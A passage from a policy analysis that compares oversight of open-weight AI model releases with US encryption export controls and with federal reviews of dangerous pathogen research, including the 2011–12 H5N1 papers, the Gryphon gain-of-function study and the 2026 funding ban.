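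The encryption study took two and a half years from Congress's request to publication. The Defense Department signed the contract ten months after the request, and the last security clearance came through about five months after the committee first met. At that pace, several generations of open-weight models would appear before a similar study was finished. A standing panel whose members already had clearances could avoid most of the early delay, though its members would still need to reach agreement. It could also review test results for particular models in weeks and leave broader principles to a longer study.

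### Are model weights like encryption?

In its comments to NTIA, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, urged officials to learn from the debate about encryption and not restrict open models. It argued that restrictions would fail to address the risks and would slow innovation.

Model weights, like encryption software, are files that can be easily copied. The 1996 committee found that export controls had been reasonably effective for encryption hardware but less so for software, which could cross borders much more easily. The hardware needed to train and run the largest models is easier to control than the weights, which fits Khawam's argument that export controls on AI can work only at the right "chokepoints".

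Controls on access to software can also block people they were not meant to block. Khawam writes that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two closed models to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for customers worldwide. The encryption rules had created a similar problem for researchers, who could not easily post code only for Americans.

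Foreign availability is an even stronger argument against restrictions now than it was in 1996. The encryption committee feared that strict controls would help foreign competitors emerge. Chinese developers already lead in open-weight AI, which makes an American restriction easier to get around.

A model is much harder to recreate than an encryption program. The methods of strong encryption were public, and a competent programmer could turn them into software. Someone could retype Bernstein's four pages in an afternoon. A rival who knows exactly how Meta trained its largest Llama model still needs the data, chips and money to do the same. If no equivalent model is public, withholding weights can delay other people far more than withholding encryption code could.

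Encryption and open-weight models both help defenders. The committee pointed out that encryption prevents crimes such as the theft of trade secrets, so it helps the police as well as hindering them. Companies can use open models to find and repair flaws in their software. This argument is weaker for biology, where a person who learns to make a pathogen can act faster than a government can develop and distribute a vaccine.

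The comparison with encryption is limited because the two technologies help criminals in different ways. Encryption mainly protects its user. Two terrorists can use it to hide their plans from the police, but they still have to know how to build the bomb. A capable model can supply some of the missing skill. Kimi K3, for example, completed a simulated network attack on its own. Criminals also use encryption in attacks, for instance to lock a victim's files and demand a ransom, but they first need another way into the computer.

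The risks also change differently over time. A 56-bit key becomes easier to break as computers improve, so exporting it hinders intelligence agencies less. A published model can become more dangerous as outsiders improve it, unless defenders repair flaws faster than its users learn to exploit new ones.

Hacking tools are therefore a closer comparison for models with advanced cyber skills. As with encryption, the United States exempted published material. The 2021 rule does not cover software that meets the legal definition of "published", and BIS treated open weights the same way in its January 2025 rule. That definition depends on whether material is public, not on whether it is safe, so the exemption does not show that officials considered published attack tools harmless.

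The main safeguard in the 2021 rule would also be hard to apply to open weights. Exporters of hacking tools can often identify the customer and refuse a sale if they have reason to expect an unauthorised attack. Developers who publish weights cannot do this, so a similar test would work only for hosted models or weights supplied privately to known customers.

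## How do they compare with reviews of dangerous pathogen research?

The American government has been more cautious about dangerous pathogen research than about open-weight AI. In 2011 its advisers urged two scientific journals to leave out details of how researchers had made bird flu spread between mammals. In 2014 it stopped funding some experiments until it had decided how to oversee them. By contrast, developers kept publishing weights during NTIA's review, including those of Meta's Llama 3.

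The bird flu papers are the closest precedent for a decision about releasing model weights, because neither a published method nor a downloaded file can be recalled.

### The advisory board

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. It recommends how the government should oversee research that could help someone cause harm, but it cannot stop an experiment or a publication.

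According to the charter on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members to the board for terms of up to four years. Their fields can include virology, veterinary medicine, law enforcement, intelligence, export controls and scientific publishing, and the secretary may also appoint someone to offer a public perspective. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Federal agencies also send non-voting members, and 15 did so in 2012, according to NIH's *About NSABB*. The board meets and votes in public unless the secretary closes a meeting.

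### Two bird flu papers

In autumn 2011 the board reviewed two papers on NIH-funded research into H5N1, a bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to Nature. Each team had found mutations that let the virus travel through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people.

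The results were valuable because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. But the full details could help someone make such a virus. In December the board recommended publishing the main findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. Two of its members wrote in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns and Casadevall, 2012) that the potential harm was "of unusually high magnitude" and outweighed the benefits of full publication.

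In February 2012, experts discussed unpublished data from the studies at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting. The researchers who ran the studies clarified their findings and then revised the papers. The US health department called the board back for a closed session on 29 and 30 March, where members questioned the researchers, considered new field data and were due to receive a classified briefing.

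According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections. The health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April.

The majority had concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that Kawaoka's hybrid virus had not killed any ferrets. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also worried that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States appeared to be withholding useful information.

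The six dissenters thought Fouchier's altered viruses seemed as harmful as the natural strain, which often kills people, and that someone could misuse the paper right away. They also doubted the benefits, because surveillance systems could not detect a highly transmissible strain in time to stop it spreading.

The two sides therefore disagreed about what the virus could do, even though they had read the same papers and questioned the same authors. The published vote shows how divided the experts were. NTIA's report presents one agency's position and gives no comparable measure of disagreement among the officials who worked on it.

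The board itself criticised the review for coming so late. It wanted officials to identify dangerous research before scientists did the experiments and wrote them up. It also complained that the government had no specific guidelines for judging such flu studies and no secure way to share sensitive results only with people who needed them. Another weakness was that outsiders could not check the unpublished data that had helped to change the board's mind.

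The episode still supports a temporary delay when a release is irreversible. The board corrected its first judgement during the few extra months that the papers stayed unpublished. If the journals had published everything in December and the new data had shown a greater danger, nobody could have withdrawn the details. Barrett's proposal to NTIA for staged release would have allowed more time in the same way.

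AI developers can also offer a hosted model before releasing its weights, an option the board didn't have in 2012. But permanently removing a dangerous ability from a model is harder than cutting a passage from a paper.

### The Gryphon study

The second episode concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or cause worse disease. On 17 October 2014 the government paused funding for some of this research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked the board to advise on a study of the risks and benefits, and then on how to judge future proposals. The board unanimously approved its plan for the study on 5 May 2015 (NSABB, 2015).

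NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to carry out the study, with Casagrande as principal investigator. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month project with three parts. Gryphon quantified the risk of laboratory accidents, partly quantified the risk of deliberate misuse, and examined the benefits separately. In each comparison, it assessed marginal risk, meaning how much the risk changed when scientists worked with a modified virus instead of a natural one.

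Gryphon lacked much of the data it needed on laboratory safety, although researchers could in principle have collected it. It therefore had to give relative measures of accident risk instead of absolute ones. A simplified example shows how this helps. Suppose the expected number of deaths from a year of laboratory work is

*a* × *s* × *d*,

where *a* is the chance that the virus escapes, *s* is the chance that an escape starts a pandemic, and *d* is the number of people the pandemic would kill. Nobody knows *a*. In the invented figures below, a pandemic would kill a million people, and modifying the virus raises *s* from 1% to 5%.

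| Chance of escape in a year | Expected deaths, natural virus | Expected deaths, modified virus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The modified virus is five times as dangerous as the unmodified one in both rows, so Gryphon could compare the two viruses without knowing the chance of escape, provided it was the same for both. But modification adds 40 expected deaths a year in the first row and 0.4 in the second. A government might reasonably forbid the first experiment and fund the second, but it could not distinguish them from the ratio alone.

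The choice of baseline matters here too. At a meeting in February 2016, Casagrande discussed comparing modified viruses with the strain that caused the 1918 flu pandemic. A new virus looks much less alarming when compared with that strain than with seasonal flu.

### Ethics, public meetings and the board's advice

NSABB (2016) noted that NIH also commissioned a separate ethical analysis of funding and conducting the research. Separating this from the numerical estimates made sense, because an estimate of deaths does not show whether risks and benefits are shared fairly. People who live near a laboratory, or in a country with few vaccines, may bear much of the risk from an experiment that mainly benefits others.

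The public had several chances to respond. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a symposium on the technical questions in December 2014 and another on the board's draft advice in March 2016. At the board's January 2016 meeting, the organisers asked discussants whether Gryphon had overstated or understated any risks or benefits, according to NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016).

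The board met on 24 May 2016 to finalise its advice. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra review before the government funded it: experiments likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance based on a similar idea, asking departments to review proposals that could create, transfer or use enhanced pandemic pathogens. The health department adopted its own review process that December, and NIH lifted the pause.

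### From the 2017 framework to the 2026 ban

The rules have changed repeatedly since then. The board reviewed the 2017 framework and proposed a broader system in March 2023. The Biden administration issued a new policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. COGR, an association of research institutions, said this policy "vastly expands" the list of pathogens, toxins and experiments that need review, and would add substantial burdens for researchers.

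In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months later. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences".

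Less clear cases go to a new independent review body, which aims to make a recommendation within 90 days. Scientists must attest in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the body may audit up to a quarter of those declared to fall outside it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. The first deadline fell on 17 November 2026, and the second falls on 16 January 2027. In July, NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until it set its own requirements.

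Some infectious disease experts argued that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion. The government had chosen to judge risk case by case instead of using a list of pathogens. NTIA's ten factors for judging a model could also be criticized as vague.

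Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and read it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If that is right, the government would now refuse to fund the kind of work its advisers supported publishing in 2012.

### A standing board or a single report

| | Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Gain-of-function review, 2014–17 | NTIA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
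| Subject | Two papers | A class of experiments | A class of models |
| Adviser | Standing expert board | The same board | One agency, consulting others |
| Main evidence | The papers, unpublished data and expert briefings | A commissioned study, an ethical analysis and public meetings | Public comments and existing research |
| During the review | The papers stayed unpublished | The government paused funding | Developers kept releasing weights |
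| Duration | About six months | 38 months, until the pause ended | Nine months |

A standing board can reconsider when the facts change, as this one did within months. NTIA delivered one report, and nobody had the job of updating its conclusions when a model such as Kimi K3 appeared. A board is also cheap to run. NIH estimated that this one cost about $147,000 a year, plus a fifth of one employee's time.

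But a board is only useful if the government keeps it staffed and asks for its advice. NIH's website lists five voting members out of a possible 25, and no meetings since November 2024. The charter posted there was due to expire in April 2026 unless the government renewed it. A similar panel for AI would need a fixed meeting schedule and the right to choose its own subjects. Otherwise, a new administration could stop its work by not calling meetings.

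The gain-of-function review also let people criticise a draft. In 2026 NIH went further with its general laboratory safety rules. It held six regional listening sessions, then published a draft and gave the public two months to respond, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). NTIA sought views before writing its report but did not publish a draft for comment.

### Were the numbers worth the wait?

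The strongest complaint about the gain-of-function review is how long it took. The board finalised its advice 19 months after the pause began, more than twice the longest lag CAISI estimated in 2026 for open-weight models behind leading closed ones. Gryphon's study alone took eight months, nearly as long as NTIA had for its whole review.

The study's numbers were also fragile, because data were missing and the results depended on the choice of comparison virus. Outsiders had little time to check them. Lynn Klotz, a scientist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, had less than a month to comment on the roughly thousand-page report, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) covers only the chapter on accidents.

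Yet Klotz could base much of that analysis on Gryphon's own figures. The best argument for putting numbers on uncertain risks is that a critic who thinks an accident rate is too low can change it and see whether the conclusion still holds. Critics of NTIA's report couldn't do this because it contained no calculation they could rework.

A study like Gryphon's would be harder for open weights. In the laboratory example, the chance of an escape could be left out because it was the same for both viruses. The unknown number of attackers can't be left out in the same way, because releasing weights may change how many people attempt an attack as well as how often they succeed. Gryphon could also only partly quantify deliberate misuse, which is the main worry about open weights. NTIA could still have commissioned a rough estimate for one risk, such as phishing, and published every assumption.

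### Pauses and the power of funding

A pause prevents irreversible steps while officials decide what to do, but it also gives them less reason to hurry. The first pause on gain-of-function funding lasted more than three years, and the one that began in 2025 was still in force 14 months later. Pausing all open-weight model releases for that long would be hard to justify. Officials could more easily defend a short delay for one unusually capable model, especially if the delay ended automatically unless testers found a specific danger.

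The US government could pause pathogen research because it funded the work. Its grants even gave it some influence over Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands. But funding conditions give it little control over privately funded research, and the 2026 policy states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require new legislation. Companies such as Meta and Moonshot do not depend on NIH grants to train their models, so similar conditions would barely affect them.

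Grant conditions could work better for biological design tools, because academic laboratories build most of them. Before the 2026 policy, the government asked the biosecurity board to study the risks of these tools, and when developers should release models or offer only controlled access. NIH lists no report from that work. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Institutions are to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but the policy does not specify whether that includes model weights.
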